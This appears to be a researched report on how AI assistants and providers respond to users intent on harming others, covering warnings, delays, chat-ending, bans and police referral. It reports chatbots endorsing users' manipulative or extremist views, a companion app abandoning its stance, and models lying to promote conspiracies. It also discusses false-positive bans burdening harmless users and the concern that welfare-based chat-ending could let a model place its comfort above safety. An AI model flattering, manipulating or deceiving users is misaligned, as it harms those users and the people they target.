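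If the allegations are even partly true, such a user may have no desire to be cruel. Someone convinced that her husband is plotting against her can see hurting him as self-defence. Each reply that treats the plot as real then makes the harm seem more justified, even if it contains no advice on how to hurt him.

Newer models usually push back, at least on short messages. For *The Company You Keep*, Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 192 prompts in which a user describes having done something manipulative, callous or self-important and asks for approval. Across four models, 90% of replies corrected the user and about 4% endorsed the behaviour. The failures were mostly in mild cases. Qwen3-Next corrected the user in all of the worst cases but endorsed 23% of the mildest, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed none in either group. Mild cases matter because the ex-partner's first message may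 say only that he reads her email for the children's sake. Henestrosa and colleagues leave open whether correction helps such a user.

In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), analysts posed as users with antisemitic, misogynist or anti-migrant views and talked to ten chatbots, for up to ten prompts at a time. Among the nine mainstream systems, one reply in 30 was high-risk, and the average risk score rose from 1.6 to 2.1 out of 5 as the conversations went on. Replies didn't become meaningfully safer when the analysts played someone closer to acting on these views. Claude was the only system that consistently de-escalated.

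Companion apps, which imitate a friend or partner, were more likely to agree. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* reports that one of them, Nomi, said "I will no longer defend feminism" after ten exchanges about the harm that feminism supposedly does to men. The researchers had set up the companions to be loyal, edgy and non-judgemental, which may explain some of the agreement, although people do choose friends with those traits.

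The same test suggests that sympathy and agreement do not always occur together. Dukić and colleagues found words of emotional support in 39% of the replies that offered counterarguments, 26% of those that accepted the user's claims uncritically, and only 4% of those that actively encouraged the user.

### A way to hold the conversation

An assistant can combine these findings into a rough procedure for responding to a user who is angry or aggrieved, though there is little evidence for some of the steps.

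| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge the feeling but not the plan | Models can do this, but whether it calms an angry user is unknown |
| Ask how the user knows what the other person meant | Good for conspiracy theories, untested for private quarrels |
| Avoid dwelling on the victim's pain | Mixed: a small benefit from empathy on Twitter, but a risk with users who want the pain |
| Raise what the user stands to lose | Indirect: informal losses help to deter crime, but warnings had no consistent effect on Twitter |
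| Offer a human contact | Mostly practitioners' judgement |

Suppose the neighbour writes at midnight that the man next door is drilling again to torment him, and that he is going round to break the man's jaw. The assistant first asks where he is, and he says he is in his kitchen. It could then write: "Drilling at this hour would make most people furious. Please don't go round there tonight. Can you sit down for a minute while we work out what to do about it?" This reply acknowledges his anger without treating the visit as reasonable, and it does not mention the threat.

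The neighbour replies that the man drills at night on purpose. The assistant doesn't know whether that is true, so it shouldn't tell him he is wrong. It might ask, "Has he said so, or could there be another reason he does it at night?" The neighbour admits that the man works late shifts, but says the man could wait for the weekend. He is still annoyed, but he has less reason to see the man as an enemy if the drilling is inconsiderate rather than meant to torment him.

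Warnings did little on Twitter, so the assistant does better to ask than to warn. Suppose a user is about to go out and hit someone over noise. The assistant can ask, "What would happen to you if you hit him?" The user says that he drives a school bus and would lose his job. He has now given himself a reason to stay in, as a counsellor using motivational interviewing would want. The assistant can agree that the job is worth protecting and ask whether there is anyone he could ring at this hour. He says that his brother will be up. The assistant can also offer to help with a noise complaint in the morning.

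Real conversations will often go worse than this. He may call the assistant useless, or say that he doesn't care about the job. If he writes that he is at the man's door, the assistant should tell him to walk away and give him the emergency number. If he stops replying, the assistant can't tell whether he has gone next door.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Anthropic's constitution lets Claude appeal to people's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. If a man is on his way to break somebody's jaw, this rules out telling him that the police are already outside when they aren't, or that Claude would be heartbroken if he went. Claude could tell a bus driver that he might lose his job over the assault, because that is true.

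Warning people that an AI will try to change their minds seems to make it only slightly less persuasive, if at all. When Costello and colleagues gave this warning, belief still fell by 9.1 points, not detectably less than the 10.9 points without the warning. An assistant can therefore say plainly, "I'm trying to talk you out of this."

Users can't be relied on to notice dishonest persuasion, so their feeling that a conversation helped is weak evidence that it was honest. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after a model had argued for the theory than after one had argued against it. Telling the model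 to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories.

False alarms are another reason for restraint. The practitioners Blasiak consulted warned that covert or pushy use of a chatbot can feel like manipulation or surveillance, and that a single misreading may permanently put someone off seeking help. A woman who has joked about strangling her ex-husband has less reason to object to one open question about whether she is all right than to half an hour of answers steered back to her temper. If she says she was joking and nothing else suggests danger, the assistant should drop the subject. If the ex-partner tells it to stop preaching, it can also stop trying to persuade him, while still refusing to write the message.

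## Warnings, delays and other obstacles

An assistant that has stopped trying to persuade the ex-partner can still make his plan slower or more awkward to carry out. Even a man bent on revenge might give up when faced with a pop-up message or a short wait, since small obstacles have stopped people who looked just as determined.

### Why small obstacles stop people

From the 1970s onwards, British criminologist Ronald Clarke developed situational crime prevention, which aims to change the setting of a crime instead of the criminal's character. Its methods make an offence harder, riskier, less rewarding or more difficult to excuse, or remove whatever provokes it. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, this theory implies that even normally law-abiding people may offend in the right circumstances. If so, a small change in those circumstances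 might be enough to stop them.

An obstacle gives an impulse time to pass. It also adds effort, which was a reason not to go ahead in the simple model of the ex-partner's choice. Online, it can also make a man feel less anonymous, because a warning about what he has just typed shows him that somebody expected people like him.

Research on suicide provides the clearest evidence that a strong intention can depend on circumstances. In 1963 the gas supplied to homes in England and Wales was poisonous, and it accounted for more than 40% of suicides. Suppliers then gradually removed the carbon monoxide. Clarke and Mayhew showed in 1988 that yearly suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they were rising in most of Europe. The fall of about 2,000 was close to the number of gas suicides in 1963, so most people who would have died that way apparently didn't turn to another method.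 In 1978 Seiden reported on 515 people whom others had stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes.

Delay seems to prevent some killings as well as suicides, even though suicidal people often have mixed feelings about dying and a man who wants revenge may have no doubts. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin estimated in 2017 that when US states made people wait a few days for a handgun, gun homicides fell by about 17%. They compared states over time, so other changes may explain part of the fall. Still, some of the buyers who had to wait presumably wanted to hurt a particular person.

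### The reThink trial on Pornhub

The largest trial of online friction took place on Pornhub's UK site. From February 2021, users who searched for terms associated with sexual images of children saw a warning page with details of Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline. From March 2022, a chatbot appeared alongside the warning. It used buttons and prewritten replies, with no generative AI, to tell people about the law and direct them to the helpline.

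Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, report that the warning and chatbot appeared together about 2.8 million times between March 2022 and August 2023. Users requested information about Stop It Now 1,656 times and visited its website from the chatbot 490 times. Helpline staff identified about 68 calls and chats, from 46 people, that the trial had probably prompted. That is about one information request for every 1,700 warnings and one such call or chat for every 41,000.

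Press reports often give a figure of 4.4 million warnings because they include the 2,208,864 recorded before the chatbot. The evaluation's total of 4,400,960 adds 2,192,096 for the chatbot period, a count that came from Pornhub's owner, Aylo. The charity that built the chatbot gave a higher count for that period, 2.8 million, which would bring the total to about 5 million. Scanlan and colleagues think one source may have counted users and the other sessions. Some early records are also missing, so neither total is exact.

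Almost 82% of the sessions with a flagged search included only one flagged search. Smith (2024), in *Chatbots and warning messages*, a report from the charity that runs Stop It Now, takes this to mean that one warning was enough to stop those searches. Some of those users might have searched only once anyway, out of curiosity or by mistake. The same person could also return in a private browser window and count as a new session. Several thousand sessions, well under 1%, triggered warnings repeatedly.

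Flagged searches also became rarer. They made up 0.101% of all searches in July 2021, when there was only a warning, and 0.080% in July 2022, when there was also a chatbot. In July 2023 the partners switched the chatbot off for four weeks, and the share was 0.088%. This pattern is what one would expect if the chatbot was helping. But in the weeks after it came back, the share was not significantly different from that in the warning-only period, although those few weeks provide little data.

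The Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink Chatbot evaluation* credits the chatbot with the overall fall, which is more than the evidence supports. The trial had no control group and no data from before the first warning. Aylo also kept updating its list of more than 28,000 banned terms during the trial, so the measure may have changed.

Requests for information fell, most sharply after the first three months. Regular users may have stopped noticing the message. According to *When information security depends on font size*, such habituation helps to explain why people follow security warnings less over time. Alternatively, most of the people willing to ask for help may have done so early on. The helpline's opening hours probably also reduced requests, as it was closed at about ten at night, when the chatbot was busiest.

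The warning upset some people who saw it. Smith describes a married man who said he had looked only for legal adult pornography, and whose anxiety after a warning affected his sleep and eating. Other callers wanted the staff to make the warning go away, and a few seemed to be ringing for sexual gratification.

Most people who triggered a warning were probably harm-indifferent, because they wanted sexual material. Many seem to have accepted a legal substitute, since sessions that began with a flagged search included about as many videos as other warned sessions. The ex-partner has no obvious substitute for revenge. Some users may have wanted the cruelty itself, but nothing in the data identifies them.

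### Experiments with a fake website

Randomised experiments provide better evidence that warnings make people turn back. Many of the same researchers built a real fitness website for young Australian men and advertised nonexistent pornography sites on it. Some of the men who clicked went straight to the fake site's entrance, while others saw a warning first. The researchers counted how many in each group tried to enter.

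*Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) used advertisements for "barely legal" pornography, which shows adults who look younger, as a lawful stand-in for images of children. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) again used "barely legal" material and compared threats with offers of help.

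| Experiment | People | Tried to enter with no warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" site, 2021 | 419 | 73% | 48–62% |
| Picture-sharing site, 2022 | 528 | 60% | 38–43% |
| "Barely legal" site, 2024 | 474 | About 75% | 35–47% |

In the 2021 experiment, the most effective warnings told people that police could trace them or that the material might be illegal. Warnings about harm to the viewer or to the women in the pictures were less effective, which is another reason not to rely on appeals to sympathy. In 2024, offers of help worked nearly as well as a threat.

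These effects are large, but each experiment measured one click on one site, and a man who turned back may have gone to another site. In interviews for *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, most people arrested over such images said they had never seen a warning, and those who had seen one hadn't found it effective. But interviews with arrested people leave out anyone whom a warning stopped.

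The picture-sharing experiment comes closest to testing harm-seeking users, because some men post pictures of women to humiliate them. But this site offered pornography in return, so it would have attracted men who just wanted the pornography and gave little thought to the woman, and nobody asked the men about their motives.

### Angry posts and hired attacks

People who insult strangers online usually want to hurt them, at least a little. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) tested whether a prompt could make such people think again. When a Twitter user was about to post a reply that an algorithm classified as offensive, the prompt gave them the chance to review it, then edit it, delete it or post it anyway.

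The experiment lasted six weeks and involved 219,052 users, half of whom never saw the prompt. The prompted users posted 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the other half, but about as many replies overall. Of the replies that triggered a prompt, they sent 69% unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. In a small sample of revised replies, 37% were less offensive than the original and 3% were more offensive.

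Katsaros and colleagues designed the prompt for people in a "hot state", which describes the neighbour well. But he would have more to give up than they did. They lost almost nothing by deleting a rude reply, whereas he may feel that staying at home means letting the man next door win. The results are slightly encouraging about the harasser, because people who often wrote offensive replies were as likely as anyone else to cancel the first one, at about 11%. However, users took less notice of the prompt each time they saw it.

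Websites known as booters charge a few dollars to attack someone else's internet connection by flooding it with traffic. Some customers want to knock an opponent out of an online game, while others are teenagers trying to disrupt a school exam. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts telling people who looked for booters that such attacks are illegal.

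*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) found that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the advert campaign, while attacks on American targets grew faster. On a common scale, the British trend fell from 3.2 to −0.1 and the American trend rose from 5.3 to 6.8. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) notes that the apparent effect vanished soon after the adverts ended, and that similar campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

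Some booter customers want something beyond the harm, such as winning a game, while others want to get even with another player. Collier and colleagues think the adverts mainly put off new customers, by challenging a common belief that the attacks were harmless and practically legal. An assistant can't expect the same effect on the neighbour, who already knows that breaking a man's jaw is a crime.

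In *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users*, Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi (2025) tested warnings on Pigg Party, a Japanese app where mostly young people chat through avatars. They used an algorithm to find players at high risk of breaking the rules against sexual grooming, or of being a target, then sent a warning to some of them and nothing to a control group. The warning reduced rule-breaking by between 11% and 22% over the next 12 weeks among players with female avatars, but had no significant effect among those with male avatars.

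Takano and colleagues suggest that this is because sexual predators are more often men. If so, the warning may have helped people who were drifting into trouble but had no effect on those who meant harm. However, the warning was very gentle, telling players only that their way of playing "may involve you in trouble". A plainer message might have worked better.

### Obstacles an assistant could use

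None of these studies looked specifically at people who wanted harm for its own sake, so applying the results to the ex-partner or the harasser takes some guesswork.

| Obstacle | Whom it might stop | Burden on harmless users |
|---|---|---|
| A stated warning | Someone who feels anonymous or hasn't thought about the consequences | A few seconds, and sometimes fear |
| A pause | Someone acting in anger | Waiting, which is dangerous in an emergency |
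| A check on identity or purpose | Someone who doesn't want anyone to know who is asking | Loss of privacy, or giving up on a legitimate request |
| A less detailed answer | Someone unwilling to do the remaining work | Extra research |

Warnings must be as honest as any other attempt at persuasion, so an assistant should mention human reviewers only if they read some flagged conversations. Offers of help worked nearly as well as a threat in the 2024 experiment, so a provider has little reason to frighten a mother who has intrusive thoughts in order to deter an ex-partner who intends harm. The assistant could tell either of them, "If you're worried about what you might do, I can help you find someone to talk to."

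Warnings also need to vary. For *Adopting a user-centred design approach for the development of on-device technology*, researchers interviewed people about an app that blocks sexual images of children. Some interviewees suggested letting users change the app's message so they wouldn't become "numb" to it. An assistant can respond to what each person has just written, but the reThink chatbot did this poorly. In a sample of its conversations, about half of those where people typed their own words went wrong in some way.

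A pause suits the neighbour best, as long as the assistant delays only the risky help and keeps talking to him. If he wants help writing a furious note to push through the other man's door, the assistant can offer to work on it in the morning and ask what happened tonight. But a message from a woman saying that her husband has a knife may set off the same detector, and she must get an answer immediately.

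Short waits add up when most alarms are false. In the rough calculation for ChatGPT, an automated screen flagged 1,140 people with a real plan each week, along with about 1.2 million harmless people. A ten-minute pause would make the harmless users wait 200,000 hours in total. If it stopped one in 20 of the dangerous users, they would wait about 3,500 hours for each person stopped. With a ten-second warning that stopped as many, they would wait under 60 hours for each. Many people would think 3,500 hours of waiting justified to prevent a murder, but not to prevent an abusive letter.

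Identity checks make users feel more identifiable than warnings do, and they take effort to complete. In *A Timely Exploratory Study of Young Adults’ Psychosexual Responses*, which concerns Britain's age checks for pornography, some participants said they watched less because the checks were too much trouble. Others found a way round them. An assistant's identity check would be hardest on people with good reasons to hide, such as a woman who has fled a violent partner. It also would not show whether a user intends harm, since her ex-partner could pass it with a valid passport.

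Asking about purpose is less intrusive. The answer proves little, but having to type one may make an angry person stop and think.

A less detailed answer leaves the user to find the rest, which may be enough to stop someone who is idly curious or briefly furious. The ex-partner and a historian both have time to find the missing details, but the historian will resent the extra effort more.

### "They will get it elsewhere"

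Any of these obstacles may cause displacement. Criminologists have studied it for decades and found less of it than one might expect. In 2009 Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational prevention, which provided 574 observations of possible side effects. They found displacement in 26% and the opposite, a fall in crime that the measure hadn't targeted, in 27%. In the 13 evaluations that allowed a comparison, the amount of crime that moved to other places tended to be smaller than the amount prevented.

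Online services can recover quickly after a takedown. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to booters, which carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. Vu and colleagues found that over half of the sites came back, typically within a day. The returning sites lost 80–90% of their traffic, and attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, but the effect lasted six weeks at most. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had little effect.

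But inconvenience can have a large effect on customers. Collier and colleagues cite a study of one booter that lost access to PayPal. Only 11% of the customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin.

Switching between assistants is much easier than learning to use Bitcoin, because the user only has to open another tab. A persistent user also needs only one assistant to fail. If ten assistants each failed to decline 5% of violent requests, about the average for the models Li and colleagues tested, and their failures were independent, someone who tried all ten would get help with about 40% of those requests. If even one of the ten declined none of them, that figure would rise to 100%.

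Downloadable models are a bigger problem. They can run on the user's own computer, where no provider can add a warning, notice a pattern or withdraw the model. The best of them are only months behind the best closed models. That gap may matter to someone who needs expert help at the limit of what AI can do, and it gives other people a little time to prepare defences. It makes no difference to the ex-partner, because much older models can write a friendly message.

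An obstacle's effect therefore depends on how persistent the user is and how much the alternatives will help. The numbers below are invented, and each row starts with 100 users whom an assistant has blocked.

| Users and alternative | Try elsewhere | Get help there | Never get help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry users, and an assistant that refuses half of them | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Patient planners, and the same assistant | 90 | 45 | 55 |
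| Patient planners, and a downloadable model that never refuses | 90 | 90 | 10 |

Those who say "they will get it elsewhere" are mostly right about the last row. Harmless users also bear the burden of an obstacle whether or not it works. Sending a user elsewhere may even make things worse. The ex-partner might leave an assistant that was asking him sensible questions for a companion app that agrees with everything he says, or for a model on his laptop that nobody else will see. This is a good reason to withhold the dangerous help without driving him away.

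But the argument fails for the neighbour, whose anger may have passed before he finds another tool. It also depends on the other tools helping. If every provider reasoned this way, each could point to the others and none would refuse anything. If most of them put up similar obstacles, a user who switches tools has to start again each time, and some will give up.

The argument is also weaker against obstacles that inconvenience users only slightly than against more burdensome ones. A ten-second warning would probably be worth having even if it stopped only a few patient planners, but a provider would need much better results to justify asking a million harmless people for their passports.

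## Ending conversations and closing accounts

Besides using warnings and delays, an assistant can end the conversation, and a provider can pause or close the user's account. Anthropic and OpenAI have both decided to let their assistants end chats, but their rules may conflict when a user is about to hurt someone.

### Two rules for ending a chat

In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation. Anthropic tells Claude to do this only as a last resort, after several failed attempts to steer the conversation towards something productive, or when the user asks for it. The user then can't send new messages in that conversation. They can immediately start another, or edit an earlier message and continue from there, so they don't have to lose a long piece of work.

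Claude has instructions not to end a chat when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. It may close the chat on someone who spends an hour demanding abusive material, but it should keep the chat open with a man who says he is going next door with a knife. This exception was still in place in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026). Claude can now also end chats in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*.

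Under OpenAI's October 2026 plan, ChatGPT can end chats that fixate on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several of its chats are ended. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), a detailed account of the announcement, mentions no exception for imminent danger and notes that OpenAI didn't define the warning signs. Since a user can have several chats ended before a pause, the first ending must be more of an interruption than an exclusion.

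Anthropic developed its feature mainly in case its models have welfare that deserves protection. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed "a pattern of apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations when it could. OpenAI, by contrast, wants to intervene earlier with people who may become violent. The two rules conflict only when someone is both fixated on violence and close to acting, but a mistake then could lead to someone's death.

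### Whether to hang up

The best argument for ending a fixated conversation is that its length may be part of the problem. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safety training can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. In the tests by Dukić and colleagues, chatbots' replies to users with extremist views became riskier within ten prompts. A new chat at least starts without the text that made the model's replies less safe. Ending the chat also interrupts a fixation that further replies might feed.

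However, an assistant that ends a conversation can no longer talk the user down. In the invented conversation, the neighbour threatened to break a man's jaw in his first message and mentioned his job and his brother only later. An assistant that ended the chat at the threat would not have learned about either.

Ending a conversation could also feel like rejection to the user. In a 2003 study of 15 American school shootings, Leary and colleagues found that the attackers had experienced rejection in all but two. Many teenagers experience rejection and hurt nobody, so this doesn't show that rejection causes shootings. Even a machine can make people feel excluded. In a 2004 experiment by Zadro, Williams and Richardson, people felt worse when they were left out of a simple computer ball game, even if they knew that a computer controlled the other players.

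There is some evidence from suicide prevention that staying in touch helps. Motto and Bostrom reported in 2001 on 843 people who had refused further treatment after a stay in a psychiatric hospital. Half received short, undemanding letters over five years, and fewer of them killed themselves in the first two years than people who received no letters. Later trials of similar contact have had mixed results, and none involved people who wanted to hurt someone else.

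Anthropic's exception seems right, and OpenAI could adopt it without giving up its own aim. Fixation usually builds over weeks, so an assistant can interrupt it at a time when nobody is in danger. It could also stop discussing the subject without ending the chat. It might tell the teenager, "I'm not going to keep talking about him, but we can talk about what's been happening at school." If the teenager keeps asking about the killer, the assistant can still end the chat.

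Providers could settle part of the disagreement with records they already hold. For each past case that reviewers judged dangerous, providers could find where an automatic rule would have ended the chat and check whether the user later revealed something important, such as a name or a date. If users often did, ending chats early would deprive reviewers of their best evidence. Providers could also look at what people do after a chat ends. If someone returns to the subject within minutes, ending the chat had little effect on them, but someone who never returns may have either calmed down or switched to another product.

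Neither company has published even the number of chats its assistant has ended. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026 and may include some figures.

### What each user loses

Ending a conversation or closing an account may deprive a harasser of an audience. Some people troll, which means posting things to upset or provoke others, because they enjoy it. In surveys by Buckels, Trapnell and Paulhus in 2014, people who scored higher for sadism also tended to say they enjoyed trolling more.

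Attention seems to reward trolling. Cheng and colleagues found in 2015 that users later banned from news and gaming sites had drawn more replies than other users. In a 2014 study of four such sites, the same researchers found that people whose comments were voted down went on to post more often and write worse comments, while those who got no reaction were the most likely to leave. Both studies were observational, so people who got no reaction may have been losing interest anyway. Attention may not be the only reward. In Craker and March's 2016 survey of 396 Facebook users, the best predictor of trolling was enjoying the power to affect other people badly.

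An assistant that argues with a harasser for forty messages gives him attention for longer than most people would. Ending the conversation removes that attention, provided the notice is too dull to show his friends. It does not protect the strangers he harasses elsewhere, whose reactions he probably finds more rewarding than any chatbot's.

Many people who behave like the harasser are more like the neighbour. Cheng and colleagues showed this in a 2017 experiment in which 667 people took a test and then joined an online discussion of a news article. The researchers made the test easy for some and hard for others, to put them in a good or bad mood. They also varied whether the discussion already contained abusive comments.

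| Mood | Existing comments | Share of new posts that were trolling |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Ordinary | 35% |
| Bad | Ordinary | 49% |
| Good | Abusive | 47% |
| Bad | Abusive | 68% |

The definition of trolling included swearing and personal attacks, which partly explains why even the calmest group trolled so often. But a frustrating test and a few nasty comments nearly doubled the rate. In comments from CNN's website, the researchers found that mood and the surrounding discussion together predicted trolling better than a person's history of trolling. People who had just written an abusive comment were less likely to write another if more time passed before their next post.

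A temporary pause suits a user who is merely being abusive better than a permanent ban, because they may behave differently tomorrow. A pause doesn't suit a user who is threatening to go next door and harm his neighbour that night, because the conversation may be the only thing keeping him at home.

Losing the assistant as a sounding board helps the teenager if it was making the killer more fascinating to him, but hurts him if only the assistant ever disagreed with him. A pause might at least get an adult involved. Constantin reports that since July 2026, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and that OpenAI is working on a similar alert for pauses.

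When the assistant ends a conversation, the scammer loses very little, because they want finished text, have no attachment to the conversation and can start another. The ex-partner also loses little if he wants only the friendly message. If he has also been going over his grievance with the assistant every night, he loses that outlet too.

### What bans have done on other platforms

Social media platforms have reduced abuse on their sites by imposing bans. In 2015 Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for mocking fat people, and a large racist forum. Chandrasekharan and colleagues examined more than 100 million posts and comments to see what the forums' members did next. More of them than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech, and the forums they moved to didn't become noticeably more hateful.

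The researchers measured hate speech by counting words typical of the two closed forums, so a user who switched to new insults would have seemed to improve. They also couldn't see what happened to users who left Reddit.

A 2021 study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them: r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who resented their lack of sexual relationships. Both became less active after the move and attracted fewer newcomers. But the posts of the Trump supporters who moved became more hostile and showed more signs of radicalisation.

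Reddit's 80% does not predict what banning a user from an assistant will do, because closing a forum breaks up a crowd whose members encourage each other, and most people use an assistant alone. A ban only takes away the ex-partner's writing tool, and it could push the teenager towards a crowd, such as a forum of the killer's admirers.

A provider also loses track of a user it bans. If the teenager starts comparing himself with the killers a month later, he may do so on another product, whose provider knows nothing about the previous month. Or he may come back unrecognised, as the attacker in the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, did by opening a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI had banned the first. OpenAI tries to detect and stop such accounts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids banned users from returning through a different account and other people from lending them one, but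 a provider can enforce such rules only if it recognises the person.

Anthropic's policy allows it to warn a user, or to limit or suspend their access, instead of closing the account. A restricted account might suit the teenager, since the assistant could refuse anything to do with weapons or past attacks while a reviewer could still notice a change. The provider would have to tell him about the restrictions, and it shouldn't keep an account open just to watch someone while the assistant goes on helping with a plan. If the ex-partner keeps asking for ways to reach the woman, closing his account is easier to justify. Before closing it, reviewers should decide whether anyone outside the company needs to know, because they will learn little more from him afterwards.

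### Appeals and mistakes

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many of those bans it reverses. It reported 690,000 bans in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
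| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the success rate of appeals tripled. Anthropic gives no reason for either change. Its reviewers may have become more generous, or its automated systems may have become less accurate. The totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, so readers can learn almost nothing about violent users from them. OpenAI's October announcement didn't include the number of bans.

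The 42,000 reversals are also a poor guide to the number of mistakes, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. If Anthropic had been wrong equally often about those who didn't appeal, it would have made about 1.2 million mistakes in six months. The true figure is probably much lower, since wrongly banned users have more reason to appeal.

Appeals can't make up for a careless first decision. In the rough calculation for ChatGPT, about 12,000 harmless people a week were still under suspicion after a review. If OpenAI banned them all and 3.5% appealed, even perfect appeal reviewers would restore only about 420 accounts. If ten times as many appealed, nearly 8,000 harmless people a week would still lose their accounts.

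When users appeal, the provider should tell them which rule they broke and point to the messages that led to the decision. A novelist, for example, can't explain a murder scene without knowing that it was the problem. The provider can quote users' own words without revealing how its detectors work. Explanations may help guilty users too. In a 2019 study of 32 million Reddit posts, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert found that people who were given a reason when moderators removed a post were less likely to have another removed. The study was observational, and most of those users had presumably broken minor rules.

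When a user appeals an account closure, someone other than the original reviewer should read the whole conversation. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers some features of Claude.ai, requires online platforms to accept complaints for at least six months after a decision and not to let software alone decide them. Because an account may hold work the user needs soon, such as a student's dissertation, the provider should also let users download their work while they wait for an answer, unless the work is itself dangerous.

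A plausible explanation shouldn't be enough to reopen an account. A publisher's letter is better evidence than a claim to be writing a thriller, though plenty of honest writers have no publisher. If the appeal succeeds, the provider needs to undo everything that followed from the mistake. That includes lifting bans on the user's other accounts, correcting any safety note that describes the novel as a real plan, and telling a teenager's parents that an alert they received was mistaken.

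### When the target is the assistant

Some users direct their cruelty at the assistant itself. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) added a rule, in force from 12 November, against "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the rule applies only to extreme, repeated cruelty with no apparent purpose, not to ordinary frustration or dark fiction.

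Ending the chat remains the main way to enforce the rule. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) points out that the new wording doesn't mention bans, but the policy as a whole allows Anthropic to close an account for any violation.

Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, rejects the idea behind the rule. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), he argues that AIs don't suffer and that Anthropic's reasoning is circular. He says Anthropic trains Claude on a document that treats Claude's moral status as an open question, then takes the uncertainty Claude expresses as a sign that the question is open. He fears that a model trained to think it may have rights would be much harder to control. He wrote this three weeks before Anthropic announced the ban and has since said that Microsoft would not adopt comparable measures, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman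 Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* reports.

The charge of circularity does weaken one piece of evidence, because a model that has learned to avoid harmful requests may seem distressed by them whether or not it feels anything. But an assistant can have good reason to leave an abusive conversation even if it feels nothing, because the harasser may be enjoying its replies and nobody else gains from them. Suleyman's worry about control would be more pressing if Claude could put its own comfort ahead of a person's safety. To prevent that, Anthropic makes an exception and tells Claude to stay in the conversation when an abusive user may be about to hurt someone.

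## Telling reviewers, families and police

Closing an account ends a provider's dealings with a user, but the user may still be a danger to other people. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian teenager whose chats had broken its rules on violence. It didn't tell the police, and eight months later she killed eight people.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI's automated system flagged the account. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to contact the police. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, later told the Canadian government that the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required for a referral at the time. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the chats and that some of them wanted to alert the police.

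On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students, an educational assistant and then herself, according to Chiang's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 other people were injured.

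When her name became public, OpenAI found that she had opened a second ChatGPT account, which its system for spotting returning users had missed. OpenAI gave the account to the police. On 26 February O'Leary wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, promising a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of returning banned users, and regular checks on how sensitive the automated systems are. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in a letter for not alerting the police.

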